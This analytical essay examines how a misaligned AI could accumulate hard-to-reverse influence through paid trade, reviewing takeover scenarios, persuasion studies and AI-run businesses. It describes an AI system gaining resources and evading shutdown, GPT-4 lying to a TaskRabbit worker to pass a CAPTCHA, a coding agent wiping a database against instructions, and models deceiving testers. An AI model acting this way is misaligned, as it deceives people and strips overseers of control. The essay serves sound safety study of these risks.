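# How a Misaligned AI Could Gain Influence Through Ordinary Incentives, Without Deception

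## The scenario and the argument behind it

Loss of control is a hypothesised outcome of AI development in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system's activity. In many accounts of how this could happen, the system hides its aims from its developers, breaks into computers, or threatens people who stand in its way. It could also happen through ordinary trade, without the system lying to, persuading or threatening anyone. An AI system with unintended aims could offer many people deals that each of them is better off accepting, and those deals could together give it a position of influence that the same people would have refused if they had decided collectively.

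### Misalignment, loss of control and influence

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The word does not imply malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives the example of a game-playing agent. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended.

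Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it less strictly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out how much the two definitions differ. A coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing would arguably meet the European definition, but it would not meet the stricter one because the company easily regained control. The trade scenario would warrant much concern only if it met the stricter definition.

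Influence is the ability to decide how resources are used or what institutions do. Landlords, large employers and charitable foundations all have it lawfully. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) repeats a fairly standard argument for why a misaligned system might want influence. Power and resources help with a very wide range of goals, so systems with quite different goals would have reason to gather them.

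*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that writers often imply that losing control of an AI system leads to losing the ability to shape the world, but don't explain how. The trade scenario supplies a mechanism that runs in the opposite order. The system first gains influence over leases, permits and people's incomes, and that influence later makes the system hard to stop.

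### The scenario

In the scenario, a small company lets an AI system run its online shops. The developers trained the system to earn money for its owner, but it actually pursues more computing capacity for itself, and earning money also serves that aim. The shops do well, and each year the owner takes a good profit and leaves the rest for the system to reinvest.

The AI rents servers from thirty hosting firms at the list price. It pays couriers to move equipment and electricians to repair the generators. Leases and company filings need a human signature, so it pays retired accountants the going rate to serve as directors of new companies and sign them. A landlord rents it a warehouse because it pays on time. A town council approves its application for a larger power connection because the application meets the rules and the town gets tax revenue and a resurfaced road. After two years, several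 thousand people have sold the AI goods or services at a fair price without breaking any law.

Then the developers find out what the system has been pursuing and ask everyone involved to cut it off. The owner can close the shops, but the council has already spent the money, the leases belong to companies with other directors, and thirty firms in a dozen countries host the servers. Any host, director or landlord who acted alone would lose a good customer, and the system would carry on with the others.

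### Five premises

The story depends on five claims, and it helps to separate them, because they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. The system can obtain money or other things people want.
2. For each person, accepting beats refusing, given what others do.
3. The accepted tasks add up to influence that people together would not have granted.
4. Nobody who sees enough to object can stop it.
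5. The influence lasts.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false, so it is more demanding than the story suggests. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33% chance. All five premises also depend on a further assumption, that the AI is misaligned.

Premise 1 depends partly on the AI's ability and partly on its access. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to bring about a loss of control. At the time, agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. They also reported that the time over which agents can work alone had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019, so a judgement of this kind dates quickly. Running a business for two years is still different from finishing a long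 task. The permissions that Bengio and colleagues count as relevant to the risk include making financial transactions and opening accounts online, which a developer, an owner or a bank can withhold.

Premise 2 is that accepting is locally rational, meaning that it is better for the person choosing, given what everyone else is doing. This comparison includes more than money. If a courier dislikes the idea of working for a machine, the fee has to be high enough to make up for that. The system also doesn't need everyone to accept. If some electricians refuse, it can hire others, as long as enough are willing.

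Premise 3 claims that thousands of errands add up to influence and, less obviously, that people would not have granted the system that influence if asked. Either claim could be false. The errands may add up to nothing, and even if they do give the system influence, people might have agreed to it. A town that would knowingly vote to host the system's data centre has delegated some power, perhaps unwisely, but the system has not gained that power against the town's wishes. The second claim is also hard to check, because nobody in the scenario asks people to decide together.

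Premise 4 concerns oversight. Each courier could refuse a delivery but sees only a parcel. An investigator who pieced together the leases, hosting contracts and directorships would see much more, but might have no authority over any of them. The premise fails if any one bank, host or regulator can both see the wider pattern and act on it.

Premise 5 depends largely on what the system has bought. Access to rented servers ends when the payments stop, and an errand has no lasting effect. Permits, buildings and a town budget's reliance on one taxpayer last longer.

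### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in 2019 to correct the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the first of the essay's two parts, society gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while gradually losing what people actually care about. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. Christiano reasons that developers search over a vast number of possible systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence would perform well, because good performance gets a system deployed and trusted. Christiano says he does not know how often such systems would turn up.

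The next stage resembles the trade scenario. Early on, the influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly "by making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They sell services, earn money for themselves and their owners, and give advice sensible enough that people keep asking for it. Christiano also worries that people may not organise a response until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them. This bears on premise 4. Fair trade would make the problem worse, because a supplier who received the agreed price has nothing to complain about.

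The essay is only a partial precursor to this scenario, though. Its first part ends in a world where "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" outcompetes human reasoning, and the main catastrophe in its second part is a cascading failure of automated systems. It spends only half a sentence, near the end, on the possibility that influence-seekers might take over while they "operate legally". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said more about whether such influence would last. He argued that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options left, and the collective system they have built could also stop them from reversing course. That argument is about an economy that AI already runs, so it gives little support to premise 5 for a single system with a few thousand suppliers.

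Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has no central villain. In its main story, competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The mostly automated companies begin trading materials, construction and machinery with one another until they can operate without outside input. Their human staff leave with very generous retirement packages, and consumers get plenty of cheap goods. In one variant, countries with loose rules attract the new companies and boom, so strict countries relax their rules or lose significance. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are bad for them, the facilities are well defended and tied to basic needs, and a government that wanted to close them would have to fight the people who depend on them.

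Premise 2 applies throughout, as the managers, the retiring staff, the shoppers and the finance ministries each take a good deal. Critch himself emphasizes robustness, comparing the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. The trade scenario is similarly robust to the loss of individual people, since any courier can do the job, but removing the system would end the offers.

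Critch's story has no single culprit, but it still depends on misalignment, because competition alone does not explain its ending. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything and trade at full speed, and it is not obvious why its output would then turn against them. For that to happen in the story, the software's real objectives must differ from what the owners wanted. Critch stipulates this, describing the objectives as opaque products of training that only loosely amount to "maximizing production".

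*Takeover Not Required* (2025), a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says most explicitly that AI could end up in charge without any hostile act. It predicts that people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically" because they benefit from doing so. The essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading systems. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the firm that follows its system blindly makes far more money than the one whose team studies each recommendation before acting on it. Going back then becomes unthinkable. For example, a hospital that saves two hundred patients a week with AI, up from one hundred without it, cannot drop the AI without letting a hundred more people die each week.

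The essay uses a historical example to show how hard it would be to stop AI. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The example supports the essay's doubt that governments could shut down AI in general, but it applies poorly to asking thirty hosting firms to drop one named customer, which is a much smaller request.

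MIRI's essay is about people who buy and use AI, but in the trade scenario people sell to it. The lock-in MIRI describes arises when an arrangement is hard to undo, as when a hospital has rebuilt its wards around a system. It therefore carries over to the town with the new tax base, but hardly at all to errands such as an electrician's one-time generator repair, which leave nothing to undo.

### Takeover by deception, and disempowerment without a plan

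Deception has been much more prominent in thinking about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the threat models, cites as an example Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument, in which a model comes to understand that it is in training and uses this to "play the training game" instead of adopting its developers' intentions. In 2023 Peter Park and colleagues surveyed cases of AI systems that had learned to deceive people, and named loss of control among the dangers. The emphasis persists in Bengio and colleagues' table of capabilities relevant to loss of control, whose seven entries include deception, persuasion and the evasion of oversight. The table has no entry for buying things from people, although it does not aim to be complete and its entry on agentic capabilities mentions delegating tasks.

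A count of the published scenarios that depend on deceit would be useful, and Stix and colleagues came closest to providing one. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to compare. But they sorted the 12 by outcome, such as pandemic, war or extinction, because most scenarios combined several mechanisms that the researchers could not separate.

Exposure is a strong remedy for deception, because people who learn that an AI lied to them can withdraw what they gave it because of the lie. It works less well when the AI gains influence by paying people, since they may still want the money even if they know exactly what the system is.

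The trade scenario may still involve deception. Developers who knew that a system was misaligned would presumably not release it, so the scenario needs an explanation of how the system came to run shops. It may have deceived its testers, as Cotra feared. The tests may instead have missed the problem, as a test with the coin in its usual place would have, or the company may have known and released it anyway. Only the last two explanations avoid deception. In the first, the system gains influence through trade, but only after deceiving its testers in order to be deployed.

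Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. The trade scenario has elements of both, since the system actively pursues influence while its suppliers carry on their normal business. It is likely to be slow, which fits the prediction in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that loss of control will probably emerge gradually, through influence across social and economic domains. Because of this slowness, the scenario can be confused with gradual disempowerment, an idea Chin and colleagues credit to Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which incentives could pull the economy, culture and states away from human preferences as AI spreads through them. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a system that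 purposefully makes offers, so removing every such system would not stop it.

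## Payment told apart from persuasion, deception and coercion

An AI system that needs a generator repaired could offer an electrician £300 to do it. It could also convince her that the job is worth doing for nothing, tell her falsely that the generator supplies a hospital, or threaten to publish her medical records if she refuses. The trade scenario uses only payment, so it makes sense only if payment differs from persuasion, deception and coercion. The difference also matters in practice, because a good counter-argument can defeat persuasion and the police can act on a threat, but neither helps much against a fair fee.

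### What each method changes

Payment changes what a person gets by accepting an offer, but not what she gets by refusing it (her outside option). If the electrician turns down the £300, she has the same afternoon she would have had if nobody had called.

Persuasion changes what the electrician believes or values. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. An offer also changes her beliefs, since she has to hear about the £300 before it can influence her. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same conversation without the money. If she would still come, the system has persuaded her.

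James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Lying is narrower, because it requires a statement that the speaker believes to be untrue. An unmarried person can deceive without making a statement, by wearing a wedding ring. People can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In an example that Mahon quotes, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. An AI system could likewise deceive people without saying anything false. The definition also requires an intention, which is hard to establish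 in an AI system. A workable substitute is to ask whether the system chose its words because they would produce the false belief.

Coercion is the hardest of the four to define. The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* summarises. For Nozick, a coercer tries to keep someone from doing something by announcing a consequence that would make doing it worse than not doing it. The other person believes the announcement and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

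But an ordinary offer has the same structure as a threat. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company that sells a life-saving drug. The difference depends on the baseline, which is what would normally happen without the proposal. A proposal is a threat, rather than an offer, if it makes refusing worse than the baseline. The robber's victim would normally keep both the money and the life, so refusing the robber leaves them worse off. The patient would die without the drug anyway, so refusing the company does not.

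But people can disagree about the baseline. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the encyclopedia treats as the standard starting point, uses a moral baseline throughout. In Wertheimer's view, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice except to give in.

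Suppose the AI system in the scenario pays a large share of a town's taxes and tells the council that it will move away unless the town approves a second power line. Nozick and Wertheimer would probably disagree about whether this is coercion. The town has no right to keep a taxpayer, so it isn't coercion by Wertheimer's test. But the council expected the taxes to continue and would rather have the proposal judged against that expectation, which makes it a threat by Nozick's rule. The first power line raised no such problem, because the town did not yet have the tax revenue to lose. On Nozick's account, then, a system that begins by paying people could end up coercing them simply because they have come to count on the money.

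Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure don't fit neatly into any of the four methods, and most people would call them manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or puts them under pressure. The trade scenario excludes all of these forms of manipulation. Joseph Raz held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A fee, by contrast, adds an option without changing how the person decides.

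### Hard cases

A courier takes a delivery job from an app under a company's name and assumes that a person runs the company. If the AI system signs its messages "Daniel" and adds a photograph of a man, it has deceived her in the same way as the unmarried person with the ring. If it has done nothing to encourage her assumption, the answer depends on whether silence can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that allowing someone to go on without a true belief is a form of deception. Mahon presents the opposing view that keeping people "in the dark" leaves them ignorant rather than mistaken. This narrower view fits ordinary trade better, because on the broader one a customer who buys a hammer and deliberately keeps its purpose private could be deceiving the shopkeeper.

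The courier's assumption that the client is human may also become less common. AI systems already hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman and at the shop Andon Market, and someone who knows this has less reason to make that assumption.

A more serious problem arises when a retired accountant agrees to sign a company's filings but would refuse if she knew that the company's real purpose was to gather computing capacity for an AI system. The system has told her nothing false, and she knows what she will earn, but she accepts the payment only because she does not know the company's purpose. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation includes versions of this definition in which only the influencer's intention is hidden. But these versions typically require the manipulator to project a false intention or obscure the real one,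 and a system that has never discussed its purpose has done neither.

The case would be different if the system took steps to keep her from finding out. The trade scenario allows the system to spread its leases over six companies for an ordinary business reason, such as each lease needing a separate director, but not to keep people from connecting them. Doing it for the second reason is concealment even if every filing is accurate, though an investigator who had only the filings could not tell which reason the system had.

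Job descriptions always leave things out, so a selective one is not automatically deceptive. "Repair two diesel generators at this address for £300" gives the electrician no particular idea of what the generators are for. "Repair the backup generators of a busy online retailer" is also true, since the system does run shops. But if most of the power goes to the system's own servers, and the system chose that wording to make her think otherwise, the second description is a palter and is less honest than the first, even though it contains more information.

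A worker with no other income may go without food if she refuses a job, and it is natural to feel that she has no real choice. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) is a prominent defence of the view that some offers coerce. For Zimmerman, whether an offer is coercive depends on how the worker came to be so poor. As the encyclopedia's entry on coercion explains it, an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island is not coercing her, because even a pittance improves her situation. If the same employer has been stopping people from building boats, the offer is coercive, because she could otherwise have left and found something better. An employer who merely takes advantage of her poverty may be exploiting her, which Zimmerman treats as a separate wrong. Joan McGregor goes further and counts it as coercion when a stronger party exploits someone who depends on it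 to avoid a serious harm, whoever caused the dependence.

Under Zimmerman's distinction, an AI system's job offer could be coercive or not. If a courier lost her last job because the system's shops sold goods more cheaply than her employer did, that looks like normal competition. If the system had bought up the rival delivery firms so that she had to work for it, it would resemble the employer who stops the boats. The scenario does not depend on desperate people, though, since the retired accountants have pensions and the hosting firms have other customers.

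A very large payment may also seem coercive. Joel Feinberg judged coercion by the pressure on a person's will. According to the encyclopedia, one difficulty with this account is that an extremely tempting offer could count as coercion. Someone offered £1 million to sign a form may feel unable to say no. But unlike the victim of a threat, she can refuse and be as well off as before. The trade scenario also has little need for such offers, since it relies on payment at the going rate.

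The best-known case of an AI system recruiting a worker falls outside the scenario because the system lied to the worker. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

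GPT-4 is long out of date, and the case now matters mainly as history. The model lied, since its statement contradicted its own written reasoning. The lie may have been unnecessary, because the same worker or another one might have solved the puzzle for the usual fee even if the model had admitted to being software. That exchange would still have deceived the website's owner, who had set the puzzle to keep programs out. A system that pays an informed worker to help it mislead someone else is still practicing deception.

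### The strict case and the silent case

These examples suggest two versions of the scenario. In the strict case, everyone knows what the system is and what its goals are, and each person still accepts. In the silent case, the system says nothing false, but people do not know what their tasks add up to. The silent case must also exclude active concealment and true statements meant to mislead, because those are forms of deception.

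The courier and the accountant both belong to the silent case, though they lack different facts. The courier does not know that her client is an AI, while the accountant might know this but not know the AI's aims. A landlord could read a full statement of those aims and still not know how far the system had got towards them, for example that it had signed forty other leases.

The story in which an AI runs a small company's shops starts as the silent case and becomes the strict one when the developers tell everyone what the system has been pursuing. Any hosting firm that keeps the account after that does so with full knowledge. The strict case depends on what incentives might lead people to accept even though they are worse off as a group.

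### Whether a misaligned system must hide its aims

One objection is that a misaligned system would have to hide its aims from its developers, who would retrain it if they knew, and from its owner, who would presumably stop trusting it with the shops. If so, the system must deceive at least these people, and it never gains influence entirely without deception.

The objection holds for many versions of the scenario, because developers are more likely than a courier to ask the relevant questions. But a system can have unintended aims without hiding anything, if nobody thought to test for them, as with the agent that went to the coin's old location.

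People may also know what the system is doing and accept it. An owner who learns that it puts its spare profits into servers might not mind, as long as the remaining profits are good. The owner would have to be fairly tolerant, but could keep the system without approving of its aim if they preferred the money to the trouble of replacing it.

The system is even less likely to have to lie to its suppliers, because many of them will never ask why it wants their services. Couriers do not usually ask customers why they want a parcel, and a hosting firm that is paid each month has little reason to investigate a customer's ultimate goals. The TaskRabbit worker did ask, however, so a system cannot rely on avoiding the question. If asked, it could tell the truth and perhaps lose the worker, or decline to answer and look suspicious. Losing one worker matters little when many others are available, but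 the system would have a much stronger reason to lie if it risked losing the only official who can approve a permit.

The system need not deceive the people whose cooperation it buys, even if it deceived its testers earlier.

### What disclosure can fix

A disclosure rule could require an AI client to identify itself as an AI, or it could require someone to tell suppliers what the AI is trying to achieve. The first kind of rule is much easier to write and would help a courier who does not want to work for a machine, but it would not help the accountant, who objects to the AI's purpose. The second kind is limited because a company can disclose only what it knows. If the developers wrongly believe that their system's only goal is to earn money for its owner, they will say so in good faith. Asking the system itself would help only if it answered honestly.

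When the system has kept silent about its aim, disclosure can solve the problem once somebody discovers that aim. The accountant learns what she is signing for and refuses. If enough other people would also refuse, the system runs out of directors, and the premise that accepting is better for each person held only because they didn't know the aim.

In the strict case, everyone already has all the information and accepts anyway, so longer or clearer notices would not change their decisions. A successful disclosure rule could even leave a system with only suppliers who have knowingly agreed to work for it. Stopping the system would then require changing what people gain or lose by accepting, or giving someone the power to forbid the trade.

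Labels can also fail when people read and believe them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports on a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Researchers labelled messages about public policies as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, yet the labels had no effect on how persuasive the messages were. This is only indirect evidence about hiring, because an argument can be equally good whoever makes it, while people choosing an employer may care a great deal who the employer is.

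### How much persuasion could do instead

If AI systems could talk people into helping, a misaligned one would have less need to pay them. The strongest evidence for this possibility comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

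The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. When the researchers made an AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims. Much of this persuasion could therefore become deception if a system knew its claims were false.

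Hackenburg and colleagues also measured whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donating is closer to the trade scenario than changing an opinion is, because donors gave something up without being paid. But they gave up at most £1, which is much less than an electrician would give up by working for an afternoon without pay.

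Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants a new chance to give and could no longer detect any effect.

Covert persuasion did much worse in a field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies,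 because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the impressive results from studies have not appeared in the real world.

Getting people's attention therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty, and money can help with that. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A job offer needs much less attention, since a courier can read the address and the fee in a few seconds. Its effect also doesn't have to last for months, because the courier only has to make the delivery and the system can pay again next time. However, the system does have to pay each time, while a persuasive conversation is cheap to repeat.

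None of these experiments compared persuasion with payment directly, so they cannot show which is stronger, but they do suggest where each would be more useful to a misaligned system. Persuasion should work best on people who already have a reason to talk to the system at length, such as the auditors that Hackenburg and colleagues mention, whose judgement the system might try to influence. These auditors are few, and they may be able to stop the system. If it needed several thousand couriers, electricians and landlords, paying them the going rate would be simpler than persuading them.

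## AI systems that already hire people

The trade scenario begins with an AI system that can obtain money, or something else people want, and use it to pay for their help. The system has to earn the money, keep it somewhere and find people who will work for it. By the end of 2026, AI agents had done all three to some extent, but mostly with money, payment cards and premises that people had given them.

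### Earning money

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work well enough for a client to accept it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real assignments, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care firm or drawing a floor plan from a scanned survey. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

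The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a stronger version at a lower price than the one before it.

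These scores give a rough estimate of whether an agent could cover its own costs. The average project in the index was worth about $580, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing on each. If clients paid the average price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, Fable 5 would have earned about $92 per attempt, which might not have covered its costs. An agent that succeeded on 40% of the projects would earn about $233 per attempt. Actual earnings could be lower, because agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects, and a freelancer whose work is unusable more than half the time soon gets bad reviews. The index also supplies the projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, agree a price and have an account to receive payment.

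In Project Vend, a fuller test, Anthropic and a startup called Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agent lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared with a newer model and better tools for tracking stock and customers. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the improvement suggests that an agent can cover its costs in a very simple business. The room belonged to Anthropic, which could have closed the shop at any time.

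### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is an online marketplace where AI agents can advertise jobs for people. An agent posts a task and a price, people apply, and the site holds the payment until the poster approves the work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February.

Ninety-nine of the listings (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 used a key that lets a program post directly, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The true share of automated posting may be higher, because a program can also post through the ordinary website in a browser.

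It is harder to tell whether an AI decided to offer any of these jobs. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing them out. Other listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. This is good evidence that software submitted the listings, but a person could have told an agent to post them or written a simple script to do it. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot rule out a human operator even behind the accounts that look most like independent agents. One of those accounts, "Clawdia", advertised for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

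The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. The two researchers separately judged whether each listing posed a security risk and disagreed on only 24. They sorted the risky ones into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. The class counts add up to 35, but the paper's test of automatic screening refers to 51 abusive listings. The $25 median covers all listings, although the abstract presents it as the typical price of abuse. The medians for the six classes range from $1 to $60.

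Reconnaissance is the largest class, with 12 listings. Some look harmless, such as the cold drink in Barcelona and calls to a public library to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar are cautious about them because the worker sees only the immediate instruction. Someone who phones the library can't know whether the answer will go into a city guide or help a fraudster sound convincing. The retired accountant who signs the company filings also can't know what they will be used for.

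Workers also had little chance of finding out who was hiring them. The site's data labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software channels. The label appears to be a default setting. If an AI agent posted some of these jobs on its own, they fall outside the silent case because the label was false, even though the agent may not have chosen it.

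#### How much work people completed

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many people got work. Its 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can ask for hundreds of workers. The text states that 295 of the listings, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled. But the paper's own table shows that 168 were still open and posters had cancelled another 50, leaving only 85 with a status that implied a hire. The paper also attributes 194 of the 295 to just nine listings, which makes sense only if 295 is the number of places filled. On that reading, posters filled 2.4% of the places. Another table gives 0.8%, and the paper does not explain the difference. By either figure, more than 97% of the places were unfilled.

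Thirty-seven listings had the status "completed", but 35 of those recorded no worker, so just two listings in the sample had both a recorded hire and a completed job. Some workers in the larger, partly filled campaigns may also have finished their tasks.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many posters took the work and disappeared without paying. One of the pair applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A single unpaid application is weak evidence of a widespread practice, and posters may have closed their listings for other reasons, such as changing their minds or arranging privately with a worker.

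A shortage of applicants clearly did not hold the market back. The paper's text reports 50,953 applications, although its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Even the lower figure is about 100 applications for each filled place. But applying takes far less effort than doing the work, so these figures don't show how many applicants would have gone through with it.

By December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, up from the 539,000 registered workers it had reported in February. These are people offering to work, but the number of completed jobs could be small.

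The study does not identify the people or companies behind the software accounts, but the marketplace is easier to find. It issues the keys and holds the payments, so it could close an account without knowing whether a person or an AI was running it. Payments made outside the site are harder to block. Thirteen listings quoted prices in cryptocurrency, which software can hold without a bank account.

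### Andon Market

Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the owners gave the agent $100,000 and a three-year lease, but according to The Next Web, Andon Labs signed the lease. The company also gave Luna a corporate card and internet access and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers.

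To find them, Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held interviews of five to 15 minutes. RetailWire reported that it offered jobs to about half of the applicants. Both RetailWire and The Next Web found that applicants could go through the hiring process without learning that Luna was an AI, unless they asked. Luna said being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

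Luna didn't mention in the advertisement that it was an AI because it expected some people to lose interest if they knew. This was not a lie, and applicants who asked could find out, but it makes the applications poor evidence that people will knowingly accept work from an AI. The behaviour of the two employees is better evidence, since they could hardly have worked for long in a widely publicised AI-run shop without learning that an AI managed it.

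Even so, they do not depend on Luna for their wages, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protections, Lichtenberg reports. The company's launch announcement promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added, "For now." Their example shows that people will take instructions from an AI when an ordinary company guarantees the job. A courier whose only contract was with the AI system would be taking a greater risk.

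In August Luna became known for dismissing one of its workers. TIME's headline credited Claude with the firing (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers*). According to The Next Web's account of the logs, Andon Labs played a much larger part than that headline suggests. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded with warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

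Luna does make smaller decisions without help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices and schedules, and consulting "the Board" when it gets stuck. Many of these decisions have gone badly. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. When two psychiatrists tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop didn't have permission to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

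Andon Labs has a second business of this kind, a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of its agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the agent's stranger purchases. But the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

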